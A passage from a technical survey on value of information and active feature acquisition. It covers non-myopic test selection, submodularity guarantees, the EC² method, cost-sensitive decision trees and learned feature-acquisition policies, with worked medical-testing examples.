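An obvious fix is to value tests in groups as well as singly. Thirty tests can form over a billion groups, so Heckerman and colleagues consider at most thirty of them. If any test has a positive net value on its own, they run the best one. Otherwise they rank the tests from highest to lowest net value and calculate the net value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, they run the first test on the list and repeat the calculation with the updated belief.

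This solves the exclusive-or puzzle, because the two bits together are worth 0.5 and cost 0.2.

Going through every combination of results is impractical for a large group, so Heckerman and colleagues use weights of evidence instead. The weight of a result is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio,

$$w = \ln\frac{p(\text{result}\mid\text{sick})}{p(\text{result}\mid\text{healthy})}.$$

If the tests are conditionally independent, their weights add up. A doctor with treatment threshold $p^*$ and a patient whose prior probability of disease is $p$ should treat if the total exceeds

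$$W^* = \ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve, so the analyst needs only the mean and variance of each test's weight in sick patients and in healthy ones. Adding the means and variances across tests gives a bell curve for each group, and the area under each curve to the right of $W^*$ is the share of that group the doctor would treat.

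For example, suppose the doctor has twenty weak tests, each with a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 55% and a cost of 0.1. If a patient has a 20% probability of disease, a negative result lowers it only to 15.4%, still above the threshold of 14.3%. No single test can change the treatment, so a doctor following the myopic rule runs none of them.

A positive result has a weight of 0.288 and a negative one −0.318, and the doctor should treat if the total is above −0.405. The total has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 1.33 for sick patients, and a mean of −0.91 and a standard deviation of 1.35 for healthy patients. Under a normal approximation, 83.8% of sick patients and 35.3% of healthy patients are above the limit, so all twenty tests are worth 3.23, well above their cost of 2. The exact shares are 87.2% and 40.9%, but the effects of the two errors nearly cancel, and the exact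 value is 3.20.

The approximation works for two hypotheses and two actions, so a system that distinguishes many diseases would first have to reduce them to a pair such as "benign" and "malignant". It can handle some kinds of dependence between features, such as that in Pathfinder, where the features fell into groups that were independent of one another given the disease. Heckerman and colleagues ran no experiments and hoped someone would compare their method with the myopic one.

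The ranking has a weakness that the approximation does not address. If the exclusive-or puzzle also includes coin flips that are unrelated to its answer and cost 0.05 each, the flips rank above the bits because they cost less and so have a higher net value (−0.05 against −0.1). With five flips, the method pays for all five before observing either bit, and earns 0.55. With six, no group on the list is worth more than it costs, so the method stops without observing anything and earns 0.5, just as the myopic rule does.

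Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, look further ahead in a different way. They study how to pick one of several items after taking noisy measurements, a problem they encountered while tuning the settings of imaging machines. The myopic rule almost never measured a setting about which little was known, even if enough measurements were likely to show that it was the best.

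In a simple example, one item is certain to pay 0.5, and the other pays 1 if a hidden quantity is above 1 and nothing otherwise. The quantity follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the second item has only a 16% chance of paying. A single noisy measurement can rarely make it look like the better choice. The value added by each further measurement rises up to the third and then begins to fall. If each measurement costs about 0.0014, taking one is not worthwhile, taking two breaks even, and taking somewhat more than two is worthwhile. This is another instance of the Radner–Stiglitz problem, in which a little information is worth less than it costs.

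Tolpin and Shimony's "blinkered" estimate calculates, for each item, the net value of measuring it once, twice in a row, three times, and so on up to the limit of the budget. The item's score is the highest of these values. The program takes one measurement of the item with the highest score and then recalculates. The estimate accounts for long sequences of measurements, but only of a single item at a time, and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the budget.

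They compared the rules in simulations, using regret, which is how much worse the chosen item is than the best one after allowing for the cost of the measurements. The blinkered rule reduced average regret by 0.15 with two items and up to five measurements, where the largest possible difference was 0.5, and by 0.27 with four items and up to ten measurements. But with five items, relatively accurate measurements and the lowest price, its regret was 0.15 higher than the myopic rule's. Checking every possible group of measurements was only slightly better than the blinkered rule.

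These results are for unrelated items. When the items' values were strongly correlated, a rule that evaluated measuring each item at most once did better, because measuring one item helped to predict the others. For the same reason, the blinkered rule cannot solve the exclusive-or puzzle. It evaluates looking at one bit many times, but not looking at each bit once. Tolpin and Shimony suggest combining their method with Heckerman's for strongly dependent items.

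### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

In all the failures so far, a later test adds more than an earlier one. If that could never happen, the myopic rule should be fairly safe. Krause and Guestrin's guarantee of 63% for entropy, which covers sets of observations chosen in advance, comes from this idea. The mathematical name for diminishing returns is submodularity. A function $f$ that gives the value of a set of observations is submodular if, for any set $A$, any larger set $B$ that contains it, and any further observation $j$ outside $B$,

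$$f(A\cup\{j\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(B\cup\{j\})-f(B).$$

For example, a new sensor adds less to the total area covered if other sensors already cover part of its range.

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved the 63% guarantee in 1978 for any submodular $f$ that never falls as the set grows and is zero for the empty set. Suppose the best set of $k$ observations is worth $V$, and the greedy set so far is worth $G$. Adding the best set to the greedy one would gain at least $V-G$. By diminishing returns, the separate gains of its $k$ members add up to at least that much, so at least one member would gain at least $(V-G)/k$ on its own. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that member, so each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of $V$, which is below $1/e$, or about 37%.

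A doctor who sees each result before choosing the next test is following a policy, and the theorem about sets does not apply. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend it. Write $\Delta(j\mid\psi)$ for the expected gain from observation $j$ after the results $\psi$. The problem is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(j\mid\psi)\;\ge\;\Delta(j\mid\psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ consists of the results in $\psi$ and some more. The inequality has to hold for every possible set of results, however unlikely. If $\Delta(j\mid\psi)$ is also never negative, a greedy policy that makes $k$ observations achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the expected value of the best policy that makes $k$ observations.

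Sensors that may break down satisfy the condition if they fail independently. The expected gain from a new sensor is the chance that it works times the area it would cover that no working sensor already covers, and that area cannot grow as more sensors are installed.

The guarantee weakens only moderately if the gains are estimates. A policy whose choice is always at least half as good as the best available one is still guaranteed 39%. If observations differ in cost, the greedy policy should choose the highest gain per unit of cost. Because returns diminish, a test's present gain can't exceed an old estimate of it, so a program can skip re-evaluating any test whose old estimate is below another test's current gain. On two sensor problems, this made the greedy policy roughly 4 to 40 times faster.

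The theorem guarantees a policy's gain for a fixed amount of testing, but not its net value after test costs. Suppose the best plan gains 10 and its tests cost 6, for a net value of 4. A greedy policy whose tests are equal in number and total cost is guaranteed to gain only 6.3, so its guaranteed net value is only 0.3.

Golovin and Krause show that without adaptive submodularity, on standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any reasonable factor of the best policy's. Their extreme examples are treasure hunts in which groups of observations encode the treasure's location in a complicated way.

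### Entropy after a surprise

The common measures of what a test achieves do not qualify. Krause and Guestrin use the exclusive-or puzzle to show that entropy reduction fails in general. Seeing either bit alone leaves the entropy of the answer at 1 bit, while seeing both reduces it to zero. But the two bits are not conditionally independent given the answer, since anyone who knows the answer can work out one bit from the other. A naive Bayes model assumes this independence, and entropy reduction is then submodular for sets chosen in advance.

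Even when tests are conditionally independent, the reduction in entropy is not adaptive submodular, because a surprising result can make the next test more informative. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of disease and can take two conditionally independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Either test would initially reduce the entropy by only 0.032 bits on average, because the doctor is already nearly sure that the patient doesn't have the disease. If the first test is positive, the probability of disease rises to 8.4%, and the second test would then reduce the entropy by an average of 0.124 bits, almost four times as much. Averaged over both possible results of the first test, the second test's expected reduction is 0.030 bits, slightly less than at the start. The theorem for fixed sets concerns only this average, but adaptive submodularity requires that the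 expected reduction not increase after any result, including a positive one.

According to Aronsson and colleagues, adaptive submodularity also fails if the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With the four faults, for example, the first test adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, and the second adds 50.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show how costly this can be. One instance of their construction has 1,024 diseases, each in two forms, with all 2,048 combinations equally likely. The doctor needs to know the disease but not the form. The following tests are available at the same price:

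- One test reveals the form.
- Ten tests each reveal one binary digit of the disease's number, but give the opposite answer in patients with one of the two forms.
- Another 1,024 tests each check for a single disease.

A doctor who finds out the form first can then read off the ten digits, so eleven tests are enough. But until the doctor knows the form, a digit test doesn't change the probability of any disease. A greedy rule therefore checks the diseases one at a time and needs about 512 tests on average. This happens with any rule that scores a test only by the resulting beliefs about the disease, including rules that maximise the value of information or the reduction in entropy. With $n$ combinations, the greedy rule needs more tests than the best strategy by a factor that grows like $n/\log n$.

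Greedy entropy reduction does much better in some other problems. If tests never err and the aim is to identify one hypothesis out of $n$, as in the game of twenty questions, its average cost is at most a multiple of $\log n$ times the best, and no efficient method can do better in general. (With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and a question that always halves the list, it is optimal and takes ten questions.)

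When tests can give wrong results, *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) identifies problems in which the greedy policy is provably near-optimal even if the noise is persistent, meaning that repeating a test repeats any error. The guarantee depends on how well separated the observations remain despite the noise. If the separation is too small, the greedy policy can fail to choose informative tests.

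Greedy entropy reduction is among the most common rules in active feature acquisition. Aronsson and colleagues derive it directly from the myopic rule. With log loss, the value of one more feature $x_j$, given the features $x_S$ already seen, is the expected drop in the entropy of the label $y$. This drop is called the conditional mutual information (CMI), written $I(y;x_j\mid x_S)$. The program acquires the feature with the highest CMI minus cost, and stops when no feature's CMI exceeds its cost. So for log loss, the learned methods that follow this rule aim at $V_{\text{look}}-V_{\text{now}}$, one step at a time.

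The rule often performs well, but its theoretical support is weaker than citations may suggest. In *Learning-To-Measure*, Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues (2026) train a program to maximise CMI and cite both *Adaptive Submodularity* and *Sequential Information Maximization* for the claim that greedy policies are near-optimal under certain conditions. When features are noisy, only *Sequential Information Maximization* applies, because CMI does not meet the condition in *Adaptive Submodularity*.

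### Counting the pairs still to separate

Golovin and colleagues recover a guarantee by changing what the greedy rule maximises. Their method is called EC², for "equivalence class edge cutting", and works as follows:

1. List every possible combination of results that the full set of tests could produce, with its probability.
2. Sort the combinations into classes according to the decision that would be best after seeing all of those results.
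3. Draw a line, or edge, between every two combinations that belong to different classes, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
4. Choose the test that is expected to remove the most weight per unit of cost. A result removes an edge if it rules out the combination at either end.
5. Repeat until no edges remain. Every combination still possible then leads to the same decision.

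In the exclusive-or puzzle the combinations are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The bits match in 00 and 11 and differ in the other two, so there are four edges, each with a weight of 1/16. If the first bit is 0, that rules out 10 and 11 and leaves only the edge between 00 and 01. The first bit has then removed three of the four edges, although it has not changed the chance of a correct guess. The second bit removes the last edge, so returns diminish when measured by edges removed, even though they increase when measured by the chance of a correct guess.

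Golovin and colleagues prove that the weight removed is adaptive submodular, whatever the correlations between the tests. From this they conclude that EC² costs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times as much on average as the cheapest policy that always reaches the same decision, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely combination. For the 2,048 combinations of disease and form, that is a factor of about 16. EC² does far better there because it uses only the eleven tests that halve the list. The general bound relies on a theorem from an early version of *Adaptive Submodularity*. The revised version gives a weaker bound for problems of this type, one that contains the square of a logarithm.

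Listing every combination is impractical if there are many noisy tests, so Golovin and colleagues also designed a faster approximation, EffECXtive. It chooses the test that most increases the expected sum of the squared probabilities of the hypotheses. They tried using it to find out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles, where each test is a choice between two gambles.

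In 1,000 simulated cases with noisy answers, EffECXtive identified the right theory more often than greedy entropy reduction did, and entropy reduction did better than choosing tests at random. Choosing tests by their myopic value of information did significantly worse than random choice. One likely reason is that a single noisy answer seldom changes which theory is most probable, so most tests appear to be worth nothing. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, entropy reduction did marginally better than EffECXtive.

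The approximation loses EC²'s protection. Its score depends only on beliefs about the hypotheses, so it is one of the rules that can need 512 tests instead of eleven. It also assigns no value to either bit of the exclusive-or puzzle.

EC² looks for the cheapest way to reach the decision that all the tests together would support. Unlike the doctor, it doesn't weigh the benefit of reaching that decision against the cost. In the earlier example, the single test was worth 5.2 and cost 6, so the doctor should skip it and treat straight away. EC² would run the test, because only the result settles what a fully informed doctor would do.

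EC² can also choose irrelevant tests before relevant ones. Suppose the exclusive-or puzzle again includes coin flips unrelated to the answer, this time ten of them at 0.05 each. Observing a flip halves the list of combinations and so removes three quarters of the edges, just as looking at a bit does, but at half the cost. EC² therefore observes all ten flips before it looks at either bit. Its net payoff is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, less than the 0.5 that the myopic rule gets by guessing. The guarantee still holds, because the total cost is 3.5 times the minimum and the bound allows more than 17 times.

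Drawing the edges between underlying causes, such as diseases, would avoid tests whose results are irrelevant. But *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when tests are noisy, some of those edges may remain even after every test, because the results never completely rule out the wrong cause. Aronsson and colleagues write that EC² and its direct extensions are the only objectives suited to active feature acquisition that researchers have shown to be adaptive submodular. They add that a policy can be near-optimal for EC² and still make a poor trade-off between prediction quality and feature cost.

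## The same problem with probabilities learned from data

An active feature acquisition (AFA) program faces a problem with the same mathematical form as the doctor's in the earlier examples, but it has to estimate from past cases the probabilities that the doctor already knew.

### The objective and its recursion

Each case has features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ and a label $y$, such as "heart attack" or "no heart attack". Feature $j$ costs $c_j$. $S$ is the set of features acquired so far, $x_S$ is their values and $c(S)$ is their total cost. A predictor $f$ maps $x_S$ to a prediction, and a policy $\pi$ maps $x_S$ to either the next feature to acquire or the instruction to stop and predict.

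Most models need a value for every input, but this predictor has to work with any subset. The usual solution is to enter a zero for each missing value and add a second list that marks which values were measured, so that the model can distinguish an unmeasured temperature from a temperature of zero. Programmers then train the predictor on complete records with random parts hidden.

Aronsson and colleagues give the standard objective as

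$$\min_{f,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x_S),y)+\alpha\,c(S)\big]\quad\text{with } c(S)\le B \text{ in every case},$$

where $S$ is now the set that the policy has acquired when it stops. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction is, $\alpha$ is the price of a unit of feature cost in units of loss, and $B$ is a cap on spending. The value of the best policy that acquires at most $k$ more features is

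$$V_k(x_S)=\max\Big\{V_0(x_S),\ \max_{j}\Big[-\alpha c_j+\sum_z p(x_j=z\mid x_S)\,V_{k-1}(x_S,\,x_j=z)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $j$ ranges over the features that are still missing and affordable.

This is the doctor's recursion with three terms changed. The value of stopping, $V_0(x_S)$, is now minus the expected loss of the prediction instead of the expected payoff of the best action. The cost of a test is now $\alpha c_j$. The probability of each result now comes from a distribution learned from data instead of from the doctor's belief and the test's known error rates. The last term is still the value of continuing in the best way after that result.

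The recursion solves the objective because, in each case, the program incurs $\alpha c_j for each feature it acquires and then the loss $\ell$ on its prediction, and the objective is the average of this total. Aronsson and colleagues credit this connection to a 2011 paper on reinforcement learning, but a 2005 paper on medical diagnosis, described below, had already set up the same kind of decision process.

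The doctor's problem fits the objective, with a loss of 60 for leaving a sick patient untreated, a loss of 10 for treating a healthy one, and $\alpha$ equal to 1. The test then lowers the expected loss from 8 to 2.8, the same gain of 5.2 as before.

The one difference inside $V_0$ is that the doctor picks the best action for the current belief, while the AFA program uses whatever its predictor outputs. Good's theorem says that free information cannot hurt on average, but this holds only if the predictor makes the best use of the features it has, because a badly trained predictor can do worse with an extra feature than without it.

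### What matches and what does not

| | Classical value of information | Active feature acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown state | Sick or healthy, oil or no oil | The label |
| Source of the probabilities | Expert judgement or published error rates | A model fitted to past cases |
| Source of the payoffs | What each outcome is worth to the decision maker | Usually a standard loss, such as log loss or the share of wrong predictions |
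| Source of the costs | Measured in the same unit as the payoffs | Often 1 per feature, converted by $\alpha$ |
| What is known beforehand | How each test behaves | Every feature and label of the training cases |
| What may be decided at the end | Any available action | A prediction |
| When to stop | When no further plan is worth its cost | The same under a price, but under a cap when the budget runs out |

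The payoffs are the most consequential mismatch. Take the patient with a 20% chance of disease and the three cutoffs for a positive result discussed earlier:

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Value to the doctor | Fall in wrong predictions | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 5.2 | 2 points | 0.25 bits |
| Strict | 70% | 95% | 4.0 | 10 points | 0.27 bits |
| Loose | 97% | 60% | 4.4 | 0 points | 0.18 bits |

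A program that minimises wrong predictions or log loss would choose the strict cutoff, which is the worst of the three for the doctor. Changing $\alpha$ does not help, because it alters the cost of features relative to errors but not how much worse a missed disease is than an unnecessary treatment.

The AFA objective does not require a standard loss. *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2019) recommends using the real costs of each kind of error when they are known, and counting errors equally only when they are not. Benchmarks mostly count errors equally. The main experiments in *AFABench* assign every feature a cost of 1 and score methods by accuracy, or by a related measure when one class is much rarer than the other.

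The requirement for complete records is also demanding, since doctors rarely order every test for every patient.

### A price or a cap

A soft budget sets a price on each feature. In this classical form of the problem, the program acquires a feature only if the expected improvement, including that from any later features it makes worthwhile, exceeds the price. A hard budget is a fixed spending limit per case, with no penalty for spending within it. Janisch and colleagues implement it by removing feature costs from the reward and blocking any feature that would exceed the limit. A feature's cost then matters only because it uses up money that could buy other features. If the predictor is good, more information never hurts, so the program has no reason to stop before the budget runs out.

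Suppose the doctor may run the original test up to twice per patient for free. After a negative first result, a second run cannot change the treatment, but there is no reason to skip it either. If every patient is tested twice, the average loss from wrong treatment is 2.6. Suppose instead that each run costs 1 and the doctor may do up to three. The best plan is to stop after a negative first result, retest after a positive one, and do a third run if the first two results disagree. This plan uses an average of 1.49 runs per patient, and the average loss from wrong treatment falls to 1.88.

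Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, prove that a soft budget never does worse at the same average cost. Write $L$ for the average prediction loss and $C$ for the average feature cost. A program with a soft budget could always copy the best hard-budget policy, so its own best policy satisfies

$$L_{\text{soft}}+\alpha C_{\text{soft}}\ \le\ L_{\text{hard}}+\alpha C_{\text{hard}}.$$

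If the two average costs are equal, they cancel, and $L_{\text{soft}}\le L_{\text{hard}}$. The advantage comes from spending less on easy cases and more than the cap on difficult ones.

The proof assumes that some price leads to the same average cost as the cap. In the example, that takes a randomised policy. When the price of a run falls below about 0.89, the best plan switches from the one above to the best of three, which averages 2.29 runs. At that price, the two plans are equally good. A doctor who used the best of three for a random 64% of patients and the other plan for the rest would average two runs per patient, as under the cap, with a loss of 1.43 instead of 2.6.

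Janisch and colleagues note the same need for randomness in a third version of the problem, where the limit applies to average spending. A clinic is more likely to know that it can spend \$100 per patient on average than to know $\alpha$. Their program finds $\alpha$ during training by raising it while average spending is above the target and lowering it while spending is below. Their learning method produces only policies without randomness, so it can oscillate around the target. When that happens, they keep the best policy that stayed within the target.

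A hard budget is still the right choice if the limit applies to every case. Janisch and colleagues give the example of an online service that must decide within a fixed time whether a file is malicious. But researchers should not compare a soft-budget method with a hard-budget one, since the first may do better only because it can exceed the limit on difficult cases. According to *AFABench*, most earlier work does not separate the two kinds of budget.

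### Trees that take account of cost

The first learned policies were decision trees. A standard tree-building program splits the training records by the feature that most reduces the entropy of the label, then does the same within each group. A new case follows the branches that match its values, so it needs only the features on its path.

Around 1990, Norton, Tan and Núñez each changed the rule for choosing a split so that it favoured cheap features. If a feature reduces entropy by $I$ bits and costs $c$, their rules pick the feature with the highest score below (Núñez's also has an adjustable exponent on the cost, here set to 1):

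| Rule | Score | 0.1 bits for \$1 | 0.5 bits for \$10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | $I/c$ | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Tan | $I^2/c$ | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Núñez | $(2^I-1)/(c+1)$ | 0.036 | 0.038 |

Norton's rule chooses the cheap feature and the other two choose the expensive one. Which choice is right depends on the cost of a wrong prediction, which none of the rules uses. Turney, in *Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995), points out that a \$10 test is pointless if the worst possible error costs \$5 but may be well worth running if an error costs \$10,000. Each rule would build the same tree in both situations.

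Turney's own program, ICET, minimises the total cost of tests and errors. It builds trees with Núñez's rule but gives the rule false costs. ICET starts with 50 random sets of false costs. For each set, it builds a tree from half the training records and measures the tree's true total cost on the other half. It then recombines and slightly alters the most successful sets to produce another 50, and repeats this for 20 generations.

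False costs can help because the tree builder looks only one test ahead. It may put off an expensive test by choosing several cheap ones, and then need the expensive test anyway. Exaggerating the cost of the cheap tests prevents this.

Turney compared the methods on five medical datasets, with the same penalty for every kind of error. The results are percentages of a standard cost, which is the cost of running every test plus the average penalty from always guessing the commonest diagnosis:

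| Method | Errors cost \$10 to \$10,000 | Errors cost \$10 to \$100 |
|---|---|---|
| ICET | 49% | 29% |
| Norton's rule | 58% | 43% |
| Núñez's rule | 58% | 43% |
| Tan's rule | 61% | 49% |
| Tree that ignores test costs | 77% | 82% |

ICET's advantage was largest when tests and errors cost similar amounts. If errors are extremely expensive, the best policy is to run nearly every useful test, and test costs hardly matter. ICET also accounted for tests that share a cost, such as drawing blood once for several analyses, and for results that arrive too late to guide the next test. It still performed best when Turney removed either complication.

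ICET's lead disappeared when missing a disease cost eight times as much as a false alarm, with ICET averaging 39% of the standard cost and Núñez's rule 40%. Turney suggests that missed diseases are harder to avoid because the data usually contain fewer sick patients to learn from. This is a serious weakness for medical use, where a missed disease is often the worse error.

### Searching for a whole policy

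In *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies*, Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich (2011; first published in 2005) search for a good policy directly, whereas ICET searches for false costs that lead to one. They define a policy's value as the expected total of test and misdiagnosis costs, which is the AFA objective with a soft budget and real error costs.

One of their examples shows why accuracy is not enough to judge a tree. To diagnose diabetes, a doctor can measure body mass index for 1 unit and insulin for 22.78. If the doctor starts with body mass index, half of the patients need no insulin test, and the expected total cost is 28.99. A tree that starts with insulin gives the same diagnoses, with the same 19% error rate, but has an expected total cost of 40.14.

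Their search uses AO\*, an established algorithm for problems in which choices alternate with chance events. It keeps two figures for each situation that a patient might be in:

1. The realistic cost is the expected cost of the best complete plan found so far. At first, this plan is to diagnose immediately.
2. The optimistic cost is a lower limit on what any plan could achieve. For a test that the search has not yet explored, it is the cost of that test plus the cheapest possible next step after each result, whether a diagnosis or a single further test.

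If the optimistic cost of starting with some test is higher than the realistic cost, the search can ignore every plan that starts with that test. Otherwise it explores the most promising plan further and updates both costs. The search ends when the most promising plan has no unexplored parts, and that plan is optimal for the probabilities used.

The program estimates those probabilities by counting. For the chance of high insulin in patients with a high body mass index, it counts how many of the training patients with a high index also had high insulin. After several tests, only a handful of patients may match all the results, so the search can choose a plan based on a coincidence. In one run, the cost of the best plan kept falling on the training data, but after 350 steps of the search it began to rise on new patients.

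Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich tried several remedies. The simplest is the Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary patient to each count. If only three patients match and all are healthy, the estimated chance of disease is then 1 in 5 instead of zero, so the program still considers the cost of missing the disease. Another remedy, statistical pruning, leaves a test unexplored if its optimistic cost is not clearly distinguishable, given the data, from the cost of the current plan.

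The comparison used five medical datasets with 267 to 768 patients and 5 to 22 tests. The Laplace correction improved every method. AO\* with both remedies was the only method that won more comparisons than it lost on all five datasets. Norton's rule lost more than it won on all five. The myopic rule, which calculated the value of information using probabilities estimated from counts, was the best method on two datasets and the worst on two others.

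So planning ahead was more reliable than the myopic rule, but not always better. The best long plan cannot be worse than the myopic one if the probabilities are known. But if they are estimated, a search through more plans is more likely to find one that looks good only in the training data, which may be why the myopic rule sometimes did better.

Turney had also tried AO\* and found it too slow. In the later experiments it took less than 1,000 seconds, partly because the records of a few hundred patients contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations of results. The method still needed complete records, and the experiments excluded every patient with a missing value. A shorter companion paper, *Learning Diagnostic Policies from Examples by Systematic Search* (2012), lists learning from incomplete records as an open challenge.

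Any policy that makes no random choices is a decision tree, even if a neural network computes it. The first feature is the same for every case, because the program has seen nothing yet. Each value of that feature leads to a fixed next feature or to a prediction, and so on down the branches. The tree may be too large to write out, since one that uses thirty yes-or-no features in every case has over a billion endpoints. A neural network avoids this by computing only the branch that the present case follows. It can also accept continuous measurements, which tree builders have to cut into ranges.

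Aronsson and colleagues write that modern AFA benchmarks rarely include cost-sensitive trees. *AFABench* excludes methods that work with only one type of predictor, and it compares no tree policies. The exclusion keeps the comparison fair, because all the policies can use the same predictor. But the benchmark does not show how much the newer methods improve on a well-built tree, which takes less computation to train and which a doctor can read.

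## Learned policies that look one feature ahead

The simplest neural policies follow the myopic rule and usually score each unseen feature by its conditional mutual information (CMI), the expected drop in the label's entropy.

Calculating the CMI exactly requires the probabilities of the label and of every unseen feature, given the features seen so far. Even with thirty yes-or-no features, there are far too many combinations to estimate these probabilities by counting past cases. To get around this, some researchers train a model to simulate the unseen features, while others train a network directly on how much each new feature lowers the prediction loss.

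### Simulating the unseen features

Ma, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2018), in *EDDI*, simulate features with a partial variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns whatever features are known into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called a code. The decoder turns any code into plausible values for all the features, including the unseen ones. To score a blood test, for example, a program of this kind can do the following:

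1. Draw a code that fits the known features, and let the decoder produce a value for the blood test.
2. Add that value to the known features and predict the label again.
3. Measure how far the prediction has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.
4. Repeat with many simulated values and average the results.

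If the simulations are accurate, the average approaches the CMI. In the doctor's test example, a positive result moves the probability of disease from 20% to 53%, a divergence of 0.38 bits, and a negative result moves it to 3%, a divergence of 0.19 bits. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.25 bits, the same as the test's average fall in entropy. EDDI saves time by measuring the divergence between codes instead of between predictions, because the codes follow bell curves, for which the divergence has an exact formula.

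Ma and colleagues trace the score to the statisticians Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that experimenters should maximise expected information, and José Bernardo, who extended the idea in 1979 to take account of the decision at hand.

EDDI can learn from incomplete records because it trains only on the values present. Ma and colleagues tested it by using the records of 21,139 intensive-care patients to predict death. They ranked twelve combinations of model and acquisition order for each patient. With the best model, EDDI had an average rank of 4.4, compared with 5.4 for a single fixed order and 6.2 for a random one. In a national health survey, EDDI chose among 73 groups of questions to predict 139 laboratory results. The average ranks were 4.8, 5.2 and 5.3, so adapting the questions to each person made much less difference.

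Simulation can also be very slow. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) timed a simulation-based method on images of handwritten digits. It took about 47 seconds to choose one patch of the image, while their own method, which does not use simulation, took 0.11 seconds.

### Training on the next loss

The faster approach works because choosing a feature requires knowing only whether it tends to help, not what its value will be. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Covert, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy network to pick the feature that leads to the lowest average loss on the next prediction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, as did Ghosh and Lan.

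These policies are hard to train because training adjusts a network in small steps, while choosing a feature is all or nothing. Covert and colleagues therefore let the policy choose a mixture during training, such as 90% of one feature and 10% of another, so that a small change in the policy produces a small change in the loss. According to Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, the main difference in Ghosh and Lan's method is that the predictor sees one whole feature, and the mixture is used only to work out how to adjust the policy.

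Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, introduced DIME, which avoids the mixture. Its value network predicts how much each feature would lower the loss, and the program then picks the best. Before the main training starts, the predictor practises on records with random parts hidden. Each round of training then goes as follows:

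1. Mask: take a complete training record and hide all its features. The predictor makes a first prediction, and the program notes the loss.
2. Choose: the value network gives every hidden feature a score. The program usually picks the feature with the highest score per unit of cost, but sometimes picks one at random (5% of the time at first, and less often later).
3. Reveal: uncover the recorded value of that feature.
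4. Predict: make a new prediction and note how much the loss has fallen.
5. Update: repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out. Then adjust the predictor to reduce its losses, and the value network to bring each chosen feature's score closer to the fall in loss that followed.

The random picks are necessary because the program corrects only the scores of features it has chosen. Without them, it might never choose a useful feature that starts with a low score. The method is myopic because the target in step 5 is the fall in loss immediately after acquiring a feature, so a feature's score doesn't count any benefit from making a later feature useful.

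Covert and colleagues compared their policy network with other methods on six datasets, including three from emergency medicine. The figures below show how often, in percent, a patient with the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a patient without it, averaged over budgets of one to ten features:

| Method | Bleeding | Breathing support | Response to fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the next loss | 72.6 | 84.5 | 86.6 |
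| Best fixed set of features | 71.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Simulation that ignores the known features | 70.6 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Simulation with a partial autoencoder | 70.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 |

On five of the six datasets, the autoencoder did worse than a crude simulation that drew each unseen feature from its overall distribution, ignoring what the program already knew about the patient. On all six, the best of five methods for choosing a fixed set of features beat both kinds of simulation. So a policy that adapts to each patient can easily do worse than a fixed set of features if it relies on poor estimates.

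Simulation may still be preferable when data are scarce. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared methods that diagnose a disease after asking about twenty symptoms. On two datasets with about 500 training cases each, a simulation-based method was right 72.6% and 81.1% of the time, and their own method 70.6% and 80.6%. On a larger set of artificial patients with 200 possible diseases, their method was right 68% of the time and the simulation-based method 56%.

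### What the score measures

The falls in loss that DIME learns from are very noisy. The doctor's test produces four kinds of training case, shown here with the loss in bits and a predictor that gives the correct probabilities:

| Patient | Share of cases | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive | 18% | 2.32 | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| Sick, negative | 2% | 2.32 | 5.04 | −2.72 |
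| Healthy, positive | 16% | 0.32 | 1.09 | −0.77 |
| Healthy, negative | 64% | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

In 18% of cases, the test makes the prediction worse. But the value network computes its score before the result or the label is available, so it cannot distinguish the four kinds of case. The score that minimizes squared error is therefore the average across them, 0.25 bits.

This is the CMI again, and the same holds for any feature. If the predictor gives the correct probabilities, its average log loss is the entropy of the label. Given the features $x_S$ already seen, the average fall in loss from acquiring feature $j$ is therefore

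$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x_S)+\log p(y\mid x_S,x_j)\big]=H(y\mid x_S)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(y\mid x_S,x_j)\big]=I(y;x_j\mid x_S).$$

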